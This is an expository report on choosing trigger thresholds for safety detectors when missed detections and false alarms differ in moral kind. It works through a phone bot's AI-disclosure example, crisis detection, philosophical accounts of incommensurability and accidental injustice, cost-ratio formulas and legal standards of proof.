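# Setting thresholds when missed triggers and false alarms differ in moral kind

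## What a trigger threshold is and how its two errors can differ

Many safety systems act only when they have enough evidence. A chatbot says it is a machine when a user seems to be asking, a crisis service alerts someone when a user's messages suggest suicidal thoughts, and a social platform removes a post that looks like harassment. In each system, software called a detector gives each case a score, usually from 0 to 1. The trigger is the rule that makes the system act when the score passes a set value, the threshold.

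A trigger can fail to fire when it should, which is a miss, or fire when it should not, which is a false alarm. The familiar way to set a threshold is to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. That works tolerably well when both errors cause the same kind of loss, such as money or staff hours. It is much harder when a miss wrongs a person, for instance by deceiving them, and a false alarm only briefly tries someone's patience.

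### From score to action

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes a simple trigger. A filter called ResponseGuard monitors an AI assistant's answers. Each time the assistant completes a sentence, the filter uses the user's request and the answer so far to compute one probability that the answer is harmful. If that probability reaches the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

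A general-purpose language model can also serve as a detector. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked several models to choose between (A) flagging an item and (B) leaving it alone, and measured the probability each model gave (A) relative to (B). Choosing the more probable option is equivalent to setting the threshold at one half, but a designer can set it at any other value.

Wherever the threshold is set, some real cases will score below it and some innocent ones above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. Raising it does the reverse. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off using an older language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to detect phishing and spam emails. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way, on a sample of labelled emails, gave false alarms on 4.0% of legitimate messages and missed 6.2% of the bad ones.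 A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.8% but raised misses to 12.5%. Each pair of error rates is called an operating point.

Moving the threshold does not improve the detector itself, so a designer who wants to reduce both errors at once needs a better detector. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish-language safety classifier whose developers changed the threshold between versions 1.0 and 1.1. The change shifted the classifier towards fewer false alarms, but a standard measure of how well its scores rank harmful text above harmless text stayed at 96 to 98% across the versions.

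Detectors also differ in which error they make more often before anyone adjusts them, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. Hu tested two small open models on the same set of items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

A threshold can only separate scores that differ, which limits this tuning in practice. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the emails just 11 distinct scores, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, so every threshold in that gap had the same effect. GPT-4o gave 10 distinct scores, and Bista and colleagues had one threshold with 1.5% false alarms and 11% misses, and a stricter one with 0.1% false alarms and 44% misses. Averaging three varied runs per email produced 105 distinct scores and allowed a threshold with 0.5% false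 alarms and 27% misses.

### Error rates, base rate and true-alarm share

The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of cases in which the trigger should fire. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases in which it should not. In most safety work, the second denominator is far larger than the first. The base rate is the number of cases in which the trigger should fire divided by the total number of cases.

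People who receive the alarms usually care about something else: how many of them are correct. This true-alarm share follows from the other three quantities. With base rate π, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

true-alarm share = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

The numerator represents correct alarms and the denominator all alarms. When π is small, (1 − π) is close to 1, and even a modest f can make false alarms far outnumber correct ones. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images. At a base rate of 1%, about 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct. For an ensemble of detectors with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high, the figure would be 13%.

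The same detector can therefore perform well in a test and poorly in use. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) reports on a model that detects bad practice in the scripts that automate software projects. In a test set where half the cases were real problems, the model missed 27% of the problems and raised false alarms on 9.5% of the sound cases, so 88% of its alarms were correct. If only one case in ten were a real problem and the error rates stayed the same, 46% of its alarms would be correct. On a set of historical scripts where 31.5% of cases were real problems, the false-alarm rate rose to 14.9%, and 72% of alarms were correct rather than the 78% predicted from the test.

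A score of 0.8 need not mean that 80% of cases with that score are real, either. Engineers call scores calibrated when they match the actual proportions. In *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of work at Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) distinguish the threshold on the score from the actual probability that a case at that score is real, because the two coincide only for calibrated scores. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Applying a single correction factor to each model reduced the mismatch roughly three- to sixfold without changing any decision. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a threshold of "0.9" until someone reports the operating point that goes with it.

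### The phone bot

Suppose a company runs a phone bot that handles 100,000 user turns a day, where a turn is one thing a caller says. In 1,000 of those turns, a base rate of 1%, the caller sincerely asks whether the voice on the line is human. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collects more than 2,500 phrasings of this question. When the trigger fires, the bot says "I am an AI". If the trigger misses a sincere question, the caller is left deceived. In a false alarm, the bot says "I am an AI" out of place, for example to a caller who asked whether the shop stocks robot vacuum cleaners.

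The company can choose among four operating points. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Operating point | Misses per day | Miss rate | False alarms per day | False-alarm rate | True-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5% | 495 | 0.5% | about 66% |
| B | 10 | 1% | 2,970 | 3% | 25% |
| C | 1 | 0.1% | 19,800 | 20% | about 4.8% |
| D (always disclose) | 0 | 0% | 99,000 | 100% | 1% |

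At A, the bot discloses 1,445 times a day, and 950 of those disclosures answer a sincere question. At C, it discloses 20,799 times a day, and 999 of those disclosures answer a sincere question. D needs no detector because the bot discloses at every turn, so its true-alarm share is the base rate.

Each step down the table spares some callers a deception, but the number of awkward disclosures added for each deception prevented rises steeply. Going from A to B prevents 40 deceptions and adds 2,475 awkward disclosures, or about 62 per deception. From B to C, the figure is 1,870 per deception. Going from C to D prevents the last deception and adds 79,200 disclosures.

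Better measurement of the detector will not settle whether 62 or 1,870 false alarms is acceptable. Choosing a row seems to require deciding how many false alarms are together as bad as one miss. Bakalar and colleagues say that the people who decide on the product and its policies should specify how the system ought to trade one party's interests against another's, and engineers should check whether it does so. The first step cannot be skipped, because the answer changes the result. When Hu varied the weight of a miss and the base rate, the best choice of model changed.

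Many people deny that any such rate exists between a wrong and an inconvenience. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) traces the thought to Kant, who distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity and held that only things with a price can be measured in units. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) reports a similar point from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, that people refuse to give up a friend for money and are indignant at the suggestion. Yet Raz also noticed that the same people will move away from their friends for a better-paid job, and that people who would never take cash to let someone die will still limit what they spend on rescuing a sailor from a sunken submarine. Setting a threshold is more like limiting the rescue budget than selling a friend. The company that stays at B takes no payment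 for deceiving anyone, but it leaves nine more callers a day deceived than it would at C, to spare other callers some awkwardness.

### Much worse, always first, or incomparable

"You can't weigh deception against awkwardness" may express quite different beliefs, and they lead to different rows of the table.

It may only mean that a deception is much worse, in which case there is still an exchange rate between the two errors, and it is large. Suppose that one deception is as bad as a thousand awkward disclosures. The company should then move from A to B, which adds 62 awkward disclosures for each deception it prevents, and stop there, because the next step would add 1,870 for each. Ten callers a day would still be deceived. A person who finds that intolerable either wants a higher rate or holds a belief that no exchange rate can express.

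Absolute priority is the view that no number of lesser bads outweighs one violation. Philosophers call it lexical priority, by analogy with a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. For the phone bot, this view selects D because only D has no misses, and the 99,000 false alarms cannot outweigh the one deception at C. Chang notes that the most extreme duty-based theories of ethics treat lying this way, while moderate ones let a great enough benefit, such as averting a nuclear war, override the duty not to lie.

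*Incommensurable Values*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, describes James Griffin's distinction between two forms of priority. In the stricter form, "trumping", any amount of one value outranks any amount of the other. In the looser form, "discontinuity", a large enough amount of the first value outranks any amount of the second. A company could hold, for example, that no amount of awkwardness justifies fifty deceptions a day, without holding the same about a single deception. That would rule out A and leave the other three open. Andersson and Hsieh add that both forms are compatible with measuring the two values in units, so someone can believe in priority without believing that measurement fails.

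Two errors are incomparable when neither is worse and they are not equally bad either. Lacking a common unit does not make them incomparable, though people often infer that it does. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, compares spending a bonus on a new car with giving it to Oxfam. The gift may be morally better even if no unit can measure both. Similarly, a manager may be confident that B is better than A without knowing how many awkward disclosures are as bad as one deception.

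Incomparability also doesn't fit a comparison between one error of each kind. The relation is symmetrical, so if a deception and an awkward disclosure were incomparable, neither would be worse than the other, and hardly anyone believes that. Chang makes the same objection to Raz's example, since people who refuse to sell a friend plainly rank the friend above the money. In such cases Chang calls one thing "emphatically better" than the other, meaning that it would remain better however much anyone added to the other, which is a local form of priority.

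Large bundles of errors are another matter. Compare B, with 10 deceptions and 2,970 awkward disclosures, and C, with 1 and 19,800. Someone may think hard and find neither better. To see whether the two are then equally good, improve C slightly, by removing ten of its false alarms. The improved C is better than C, so if B and C were exactly equal it would have to be better than B as well. But ten awkward moments out of nearly twenty thousand hardly seem enough to settle the matter. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and if its premises hold, B and C are incomparable in the sense given above. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has "incommensurable" for this relation and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower one, which leaves room for Chang's proposal that such options may be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing beside better, worse and equal.)

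Some critics of this argument hold that one option is better, or that the two are equal, but that people lack the knowledge to tell. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness in "better", which has borderline cases just as "bald" does. Learning more about how callers take each error could settle the choice between B and C if the company is merely ignorant, but not if the two bundles are incomparable.

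## Deciding what kind of wrong each error is

Rows B and C of the phone-bot table are hard to compare because one error seems to wrong a caller and the other only to bother them. That description is mistaken for some systems, so a designer should check it before choosing a rule for weighing the two errors.

A harm leaves someone worse off in health, money, liberty or comfort. A nuisance takes a little of their time, ease or patience without wronging them. A norm violation wrongs them, whether or not it also harms them. For example, a thief wrongs a householder, while a flood that causes the same loss only harms them.

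### Four tests

One test for whether an error wronged someone is to suppose that the company makes good everything they lost. If they could still fairly ask for an apology or an explanation, the error wronged them. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, counts it among the commitments of duty-based ethics that people can wrong others even while acting permissibly, and that such a wrong calls for a response, perhaps an apology or reparation. So a positive result alone does not show that the company should have acted otherwise. The test is also misleading when no payment could make good the loss, because bereaved families go on grieving whatever anyone pays them, even when nobody did anything wrong.

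One way to classify an error is to ask whether it would be wrong even if nobody found out. An interruption that nobody notices bothers nobody, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985) holds in *A Matter of Principle* that a lie injures the person who hears it even if they never learn that it was a lie. He also imagines people discovering that someone executed for murder decades ago was innocent. He expects they would say that the world had gone worse than they thought, although nobody had known of the injustice.

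An error wrongs someone if their consent beforehand would have removed their complaint but not their loss. A punch hurts a boxer in the ring as much as a passer-by in the street, but only the passer-by can complain of it, because the boxer agreed to fight. Consenting to a nuisance changes very little, because there was no complaint to waive.

Is the error still wrong when it turns out to be harmless? Someone who reads a stranger's diary and forgets it by evening does no damage but still wrongs the owner. Whether an error does harm is a separate question from whether it stays secret. The victim of a hidden overcharge loses money without finding out, while the diary's owner may find out and lose nothing.

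How indignant people feel doesn't determine the result of any of the tests. Dworkin counts resentment as part of ordinary harm because people feel it whenever they believe they have been wronged, even if they are mistaken. A survey of annoyed customers therefore measures how much an error hurts, not whether it wrongs anyone.

### Dworkin on accidental injustice

Detectors make their errors by accident, and it is not obvious how much an accidental violation should count. Dworkin's essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure" considers this problem in criminal trials. Innocent people have a right not to be convicted, so a prosecutor who knowingly pursues one of them cannot justify this by saying that the conviction saves public money. But if juries of twenty-five were slightly more accurate than juries of twelve and required longer trials and more retrials, a state that kept to twelve to save money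 would convict some innocent people whom the larger jury would have acquitted. If that does not treat everyone who faces the smaller jury unjustly, the right of the innocent may seem to give them no claim to any particular procedure.

To examine that last idea, Dworkin imagines a "cost-efficient society". Its officials may never convict someone they know is innocent, but they choose trial rules by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the suffering that mistaken convictions cause against the savings. These two policies don't contradict each other logically because, unlike an honest mistake, framing someone involves a lie. Dworkin calls the pain, frustration and loss of liberty in a punishment its bare harm, and an innocent prisoner may suffer no more of it than a guilty one. Moral harm is the further injury of being punished unjustly, and it does not depend on whether anyone knows or minds.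 An absolute ban on framing makes sense only if moral harm matters separately, but the cost-benefit analysis leaves moral harm out. The society would have to believe that framing does great moral harm and mistaken conviction does none, which Dworkin finds very implausible.

A defender of the analysis could answer that it already counts injustice, since punishing an innocent person causes suffering for nothing. Dworkin replies that the suffering may have served a purpose, because that conviction may have deterred others especially well. The suffering and the injustice can also differ greatly in size. Executing a frail, sick person for a treason they never committed is a great injustice, even though it adds little suffering to the calculation.

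Giving moral harm absolute priority would go too far the other way. The state could not improve a road as long as spending more on trials would make them more accurate. Dworkin thinks most people would find this too severe, but he sees that this priority would follow if a mistaken conviction were as bad as deliberately framing an innocent person. Any public gain too small to justify framing one person would then also be too small to justify a cheaper procedure that convicts one more innocent person by mistake.

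He argues that the moral difference lies in fairness. A government must not deliberately expose any citizen to a much greater risk of moral harm than others bear. A rule of evidence adopted in advance can meet that requirement if everyone is about equally likely to be falsely charged and to share in the savings. Applying the rule later to a particular defendant only carries out a decision that was already fair to them, whereas framing someone is a new decision to injure one chosen person.

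The accused therefore have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its correct weight, and a right to procedures that give it the same weight as the rest of the community's law does. Neither is a right to a fixed level of accuracy. A court may value the risk of injustice highly and still reject a very expensive rule that would make trials much more accurate. But if it rejects a rule that would make trials even slightly more accurate and costs nothing, it gives that risk almost no weight.

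### What the position demands of a threshold

On Dworkin's position, the phone bot's company can't count a missed disclosure only by the minutes or goodwill lost. It must also give weight to the wrong itself, and it must make any improvement that has almost no downside. For example, if adding some new phrasings to the detector's training data would catch one more of B's ten missed questions, with no extra false alarms and hardly any work, a company that doesn't add them puts almost no value on being honest with callers.

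Simple arithmetic can show whether the company weighs the same wrong consistently. In moving from A to B, it accepts 62 awkward disclosures to prevent one deception. If its text-chat service rejects a change that would add only 20 awkward disclosures for each deception prevented, the company gives deception less than a third of the weight there. The chat users can object to this without knowing the correct rate. The company could not answer them by saying that it is overcautious in some third product. Dworkin denies that errors on one side of the proper line make up for errors on the other, because people are legally entitled to the established protection in each case.

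The risk also has to fall roughly evenly. A speech detector that misses 1% of sincere questions overall might miss 0.5% of those from most callers and 10.5% of those from the one in twenty with a strong regional accent. The average would hide this unequal exposure, which is the kind Dworkin's fairness principle forbids.

The argument is somewhat weaker outside the courts. Reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give moral harm, and Dworkin would let a majority vote settle the question where all the voters run the risk and share the gains. Callers don't vote on the threshold. They do benefit from fewer awkward disclosures, but if some of them would hang up on a machine, the company keeps their sales when a disclosure is missed. A threshold chosen to keep those sales is not fair in the way a jury rule can be.

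The demand for consistency is the main constraint in practice, but it barely limits a company that has treated deception lightly everywhere. Dworkin concedes that even with a long legal record to interpret, lawyers will disagree about how much weight it gives a principle. They can express that weight only by naming the gains that would or would not justify a given risk. He answers that nobody can tell how much protection a disputed principle offers before arguing it out in real cases.

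### Whether a miss is a deception

So far this report has treated a missed disclosure as a deception, which needs an argument. It is almost certainly not a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false and intends the other person to believe it. A detector has no such intention, and a bot that answers "Are you a real person?" with "Let me look up your order" has not made a false statement.

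Deception is broader, because people can deceive with a true statement, a costume or silence. Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional and call the unintended kind "misleading". Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allow unintended deception, and also deception by omission, as when someone lets another person go on believing something false. A missed disclosure fits their definition if the caller believes the voice is human. But a caller who asked because they were unsure may stay unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that keeping someone ignorant is not the same as deceiving them, so some of B's ten daily misses may only be failures to inform.

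The company is also involved, because it chose the human-sounding voice that misleads callers, and perhaps a human first name to go with it. It knows to expect about ten misses a day, although it cannot tell which callers they will affect.

On the strictest reading, the company wrongs a caller each time. One reason for this view comes from Lazar, who thinks that duties not to harm others do not depend on what a person knows. Someone who kills in an accident they could not have foreseen has therefore breached a duty to the victim, though they may be fully excused. If the duty not to deceive works the same way, each of those callers has a claim to a correction or an apology, however good the detector is.

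Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, is more guarded. He takes moral rules to apply mainly to intentional acts, and he considers a host who serves meat to a vegetarian because the guest's evil twin impersonated her on the phone and said that she eats it. Tenenbaum leaves open whether the host breached a duty but has an excuse, or whether the duty did not apply. He is firmer about the duty to find out. A host who stops asking on learning that the guest has always lived in Texas, and so probably eats meat, is negligent unless finding out is impossible or too burdensome. A company that expects ten misses a day and has cheap ways to reduce them is more like the negligent host than the one the twin deceived.

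A more lenient reading treats a miss as a wrong only if the company failed to take due care. The standard legal test of care, the Hand formula, compares the burden of preventing a harm with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the burden is greater, the injurer was careful enough. In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard argue that this test fails for organisations so large that they are statistically certain to injure someone. They imagine two bus companies whose brakes occasionally fail. Breakout keeps its faulty buses because the occasional accident sends customers to its own, safer car service. Flakeout's board refuses to hear its researchers, who may have found a free replacement. Both companies satisfy the formula because the probability of an accident is low enough, but neither takes any care.

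Helmreich and Pritchard say that care, at least for individuals, involves trying. A careful person either has good reason to expect that they will harm nobody or is working to remove whatever stands in the way of that expectation. To apply this to phone bots, suppose two companies with identical figures operate at B. The first company's staff review the missed questions every week and retrain the detector on them. The second company's managers have noticed that callers who mistake the bot for a person buy more, and they leave the detector alone. On this reading, only the second company wrongs its callers, and an auditor who saw only the operating point could not tell which company that was.

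Good averages do not excuse a lack of effort either. Helmreich and Pritchard describe a surgeon who takes a pill that ends her ordinary slips but makes her black out for about two seconds a week. Her patients are no worse off overall, yet she is negligent towards the one she injures during a blackout. A company that switched its detector off at night to pay for a better one by day would be negligent in much the same way.

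The wrong might instead be the risk itself, which every caller runs, including those who get a truthful answer. The company could then excuse itself by telling each caller how small the risk is. Tenenbaum gives a case against this excuse. A driver wants new running shoes and learns that using the car will release a virus that is virtually certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, too small to be a reason to cancel an ordinary drive, but the driver must plainly stay at home. When the risk comes true, a particular person will die, and the driver could have foreseen that someone would.

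Tenenbaum accepts that a policy may be permissible even if it is certain to have victims, as with a criminal justice system that will convict some innocent people. He argues that adopting a policy is a different act from making each decision under it. Setting the phone bot at B leaves about 3,650 callers a year deceived, and the company has to defend that number as well as the 1% chance that any one sincere question goes unanswered.

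The size of the risk may still affect how bad each miss is. Lazar holds that breaching some duties is worse the more likely the breach seemed beforehand, because taking a bigger risk shows the victim more disrespect. If the detector's scores are calibrated, ignoring a sincere question that scored 0.4 is then worse than ignoring one that scored 0.01. Lowering a threshold therefore removes the worst misses first, and a single exchange rate for all misses is only an approximation.

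In practice, the readings differ most over a company that has taken every reasonable care. If false alarms are only a nuisance, its designers can treat every miss as a violation and risk no more than some unnecessary awkwardness. They need to be surer of the classification when false alarms do more than annoy people.

### The tests applied to four errors

| Error | Complaint left after compensation? | Wrong if nobody finds out? | Would consent remove it? | Wrong if harmless? |
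|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed bot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disfluent reply | No | No | No complaint to remove | No |
| Unnoticed suicidal user | If the service neglected a duty | If the service neglected a duty | Often | If the service neglected a duty |
| Needless police visit | Yes | Yes, if private messages were passed on | Yes | Yes |

If a caller sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI and gets no honest reply, refunding the cost of the call does not resolve their complaint. Nor does it matter that the bot gave good advice or that the caller never found out. A caller who had agreed to talk to a voice that might be synthetic would have no such complaint. By contrast, an out-of-place "I am an AI" only makes the reply disfluent, and a quick "sorry" is enough to make up for it.

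A service that fails to notice a suicidal user may contribute to a death, a far greater harm than either phone-bot error could cause, but it is less clear that anyone has been wronged. Lazar thinks that duties of rescue, unlike duties not to harm, depend on what a person knows. Someone will die in the next five minutes whom a phone call could save, but a person who cannot know whom to call breaches no duty by not calling. A service whose careful detector overlooks a veiled message is in much the same position. The comparison fails if the service promised users that it would watch for signs of crisis, or if it chose not to look. Tenenbaum mentions a meat lover who avoids phoning guests for fear of learning that they are vegetarian, and avoiding the call does not excuse the host.

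The needless police visit is a false alarm like the disfluent reply, but it is a different kind of wrong. A user who was paid for a broken lock could still object that officers came into their home because software misread a message, even if the officers were polite and left within minutes. If the service passed the message on and the police decided not to come, the user would have a complaint about the disclosure, even if they never learned of it. Someone who had asked the service to send help whenever it was in doubt would have no complaint, though the visit might frighten them just as much.

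Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, takes a similar view of software that helps judges decide whom to detain before trial. Needless detention harms defendants and arguably violates their rights, and he leaves open how to weigh the harm and the rights violation together under uncertainty. He finds it plausible that detention violates the rights even of people the software flagged correctly. Punishment without trial similarly seems unjust to Dworkin even when guilt is certain, and he connects that injustice with official conclusions that discredit a person morally. Judging someone to be suicidal does not discredit them morally, so his point applies better to a platform that removes a post as harassment and thereby accuses its author.

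In crisis detection, a miss can do terrible harm without wronging anyone, while a false alarm can wrong someone but do little harm. If the service has also promised to keep watch, both errors are violations, so we can no longer set the threshold by giving violations absolute priority. Dworkin saw the same possibility in his strict state, where schools might compete with courts for money if neglecting children's education was also a moral harm.

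The designer then has to compare how grave each violation is and how many people will suffer it. Civil courts are a closer model for this than criminal courts. Dworkin says lawyers generally assume that a mistaken civil judgment does equal moral harm whichever side it favours, with rare exceptions. One exception may be the rule that a defendant in a defamation suit must prove the statement true, which could reflect a belief that leaving a false libel uncompensated is the worse mistake.

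## Setting the threshold by a cost ratio

Once a designer knows what kind of wrong each error is, the standard way to weigh the two is to name an exchange rate and calculate the threshold from it. Suppose that one miss is as bad as k false alarms, and that a case has probability p of being real. If the trigger fires, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected badness, counted in false alarms, is 1 − p. If it doesn't fire, there is a miss with probability p, and the expected badness is kp. Firing is better when kp is greater than 1 − p, or in other words when

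p > 1 / (1 + k).

When the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is one half. When k is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, so the trigger should fire on many cases that are very probably innocent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule its usual form in machine learning. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. He notes that costs can also include non-monetary harms, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness.

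The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because the probability p already reflects it. As Bakalar and colleagues point out, if a disease is rarer in men than in women, fewer men will have a probability above the threshold, but the best threshold is the same for both sexes if the errors are equally bad for both.

The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer first derived the rule in 1975, according to Dominitz and Manski (2026) in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. They asked when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Treatment benefits a sick patient and harms a healthy one, and k is the benefit divided by the harm. In their 1980 article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer added a second threshold, so that a doctor withholds treatment at low probabilities of disease, treats at high ones and orders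 a test in between. The underlying way of counting costs is older. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace it to Ångström's 1922 article on weather warnings.

A miss is only as bad as the harm a correct alarm would have prevented. In the medical version, if a treatment hardly works, a patient who doesn't get it loses little, however terrible the disease. Similarly, if a crisis service sets k by how bad a suicide is, it sets k too high unless its alerts reliably prevent suicides.

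### The rule applied to the phone bot

Under the rule, the total for each of the phone bot's operating points is k times its daily misses plus its daily false alarms. At k = 1,000, the totals are 50,495 for A, 12,970 for B, 20,800 for C and 99,000 for D, so B is best, though other values of k can favour other operating points.

| Exchange rate k | Threshold on the probability, 1/(1+k) | Best operating point |
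|---|---|---|
| Below about 62 | Above 1.6% | A |
| 62 to 1,870 | 1.6% to 0.05% | B |
| 1,870 to 79,200 | 0.05% to 0.001% | C |
| Above 79,200 | Below 0.001% | D |

Each boundary is the number of awkward disclosures that a step adds for every deception it prevents. Applying the formula to individual turns gives the same answer. Moving from A to B makes the bot disclose at 2,515 more turns a day, of which 40, or 1.6%, contain a sincere question. At k = 100 the threshold is 1%, so the step is worth taking. The next step adds 16,839 turns, of which only 0.05% contain a sincere question, so the company should stop at B. A quarter of all the alarms at B are correct, but that average is a poor guide to the weakest alarms, which are the ones a change of threshold adds or removes.

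The calculation also works in reverse, from an operating point to the exchange rate it implies. If the company operates at B, it acts as though one deception were as bad as somewhere between 62 and 1,870 awkward disclosures, even if no one there has named a figure. The range is wide because the company has only four operating points. A finely adjustable threshold would narrow it almost to a single number. If a share q of the cases right at the threshold are real, the implied exchange rate is (1 − q)/q awkward disclosures per deception.

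Bakalar and colleagues use this reverse calculation to examine systems whose thresholds came from habit or oversight. They imagine a clinic that gives chemotherapy to women with at least a 25% chance of cancer and to men with at least a one in six chance. The implied rates are 3 for women and 5 for men, so the clinic acts as though a missed cancer were worse in a man. Its doctors can then state that belief openly or, if they don't hold it, recognize the difference as a mistake.

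A simple average of the posts near a threshold underestimates q and overestimates the implied rate. On a social platform, harassment is rare and low scores are far more common than high ones, so most of those posts lie just below the threshold. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a line through the nearby posts, giving more weight to the closest, and use the line's value at the threshold as their estimate of q.

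### What the rule assumes

Elkan shows that all the costs in a two-way decision affect the threshold only through one number, the cost ratio k. A designer who uses k to represent every moral difference between the errors has to assume that the errors can be compared, that enough false alarms are always as bad as a miss, and that the number of false alarms needed to equal a miss stays constant.

A large k can represent the belief that deception is much worse than awkwardness. But people who think B and C are incomparable deny that the errors can always be compared, so they would say no value of k ranks those two rows correctly.

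Under absolute priority, no number of false alarms can offset a miss. Raising k only approximates this view. With k at 80,000 the company would choose D, but if its call volume grew and preventing the last deception required 200,000 awkward disclosures, the formula would favor C again. Under Griffin's looser priority, fifty deceptions might outrank any amount of awkwardness, although one would not. This also rules out a constant exchange rate, because the rate depends on how many deceptions there are.

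A rate can fail to be constant in two ways, and only one is a serious problem for the rule. The less serious way is for the rate to differ from case to case, as it does for Elkan's bank, which loses the whole amount of any fraudulent payment it approves. In his illustrative figures, the bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment, gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It should then refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. The bank can calculate a separate threshold for each payment. Lazar's view that ignoring a likelier question shows the caller more disrespect could be handled the same way, by letting k rise with p.

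In one of Dominitz and Manski's calculations, the predictions were correct, but the planner used a single threshold for groups of patients with very different stakes. The worst-case loss relative to the best possible decisions was 40% larger than if the planner had chosen treatments without data.

The rate may also depend on how many errors have already happened, and then nobody can decide one case without looking at the others. If a call lasts ten turns, a caller hears an unnecessary "I am an AI" about twice at C and at nearly every turn at D. The ninth is surely more irritating than the first. The 79,200 extra disclosures at D are therefore worse than the same number spread thinly over other people, a difference that is lost if we only count false alarms.

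The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which overconfident detectors like those Hu tested don't provide. For detectors that rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, Elkan recommends trying different scores to find the one that corresponds to the threshold.

### How people choose thresholds in practice

The formula is more than fifty years old, but people who set thresholds seldom use it. Dominitz and Manski searched the literature that followed Pauker and Kassirer and found that most thresholds were not based on the formula. A common choice is one half, which Dominitz and Manski regard as a convention. That threshold makes sense if both errors are equally bad and the predictions are sound, but those who use it rarely argue that either is true.

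Even a carefully chosen threshold may be published without a reason. An American guideline recommends preventive treatment for women whose predicted risk of breast cancer over the next five years is 1.7% or more, and Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of that figure in its documentation. By the reverse calculation, the figure implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who will not. Flores and colleagues report that another American body recommends 3%, which implies a ratio of about 32. The two recommendations therefore differ almost twofold in how bad they imply a miss is relative to a false alarm, but a reader who sees only the percentages could easily mistake this for a disagreement about medical facts.

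Researchers who build detectors often assume equal costs without saying so. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The metric used in a research paper influences which detector looks best, though it doesn't set the threshold of a working system.

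Some designers state a ratio even for errors that differ in kind. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, study kidneys from deceased donors. American organ procurement organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order, and a kidney that many patients refuse may deteriorate until nobody can use it. Offering it out of order may save it, but this passes over people who were entitled to an earlier offer. Pollack and colleagues count the possible waste of a usable kidney as twice as bad as an unfair bypass, so their system recommends going out of order when the probability that the first hundred offers will fail exceeds one third. The ratio is adjustable, and they plot the results for other values, so a patient who thinks fairness deserves more weight can see how many hard-to-place kidneys the system would stop flagging.

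### Standards of proof

Courts have used the same reasoning for errors that differ in kind. A standard of proof is a threshold on the court's confidence. If we treat a conviction as the trigger firing, convicting an innocent person is a false alarm and acquitting a guilty one is a miss. The false alarm is the more serious error, so k is less than 1 and the threshold is above one half.

In 1967, a New York judge found that a twelve-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the proof might leave a reasonable doubt, but state law required only that the boy's guilt be more likely than not. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. Justice William Brennan (1970), writing for the US Supreme Court in *In re Winship*, held that the state had to prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt.

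Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed, and in his separate opinion he made the cost-ratio argument in words, five years before Pauker and Kassirer published it as a formula. A lower standard of proof frees fewer guilty people and convicts more innocent ones. The standard should therefore, "in a rational world", reflect how bad each error is for society compared with the other. Harlan thought the criminal standard expresses a judgment that convicting an innocent man is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. He gave no figure, and quoted the legal scholar John Wigmore's remark that nobody has yet found a way to measure the intensity of belief.

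Nine years later the Court applied this reasoning to psychiatric commitment, where, as in crisis detection, either error can gravely injure the same person. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He argued that the state should have to meet the criminal standard, while the Texas Supreme Court required only that the need for commitment be more likely than not. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing" evidence.

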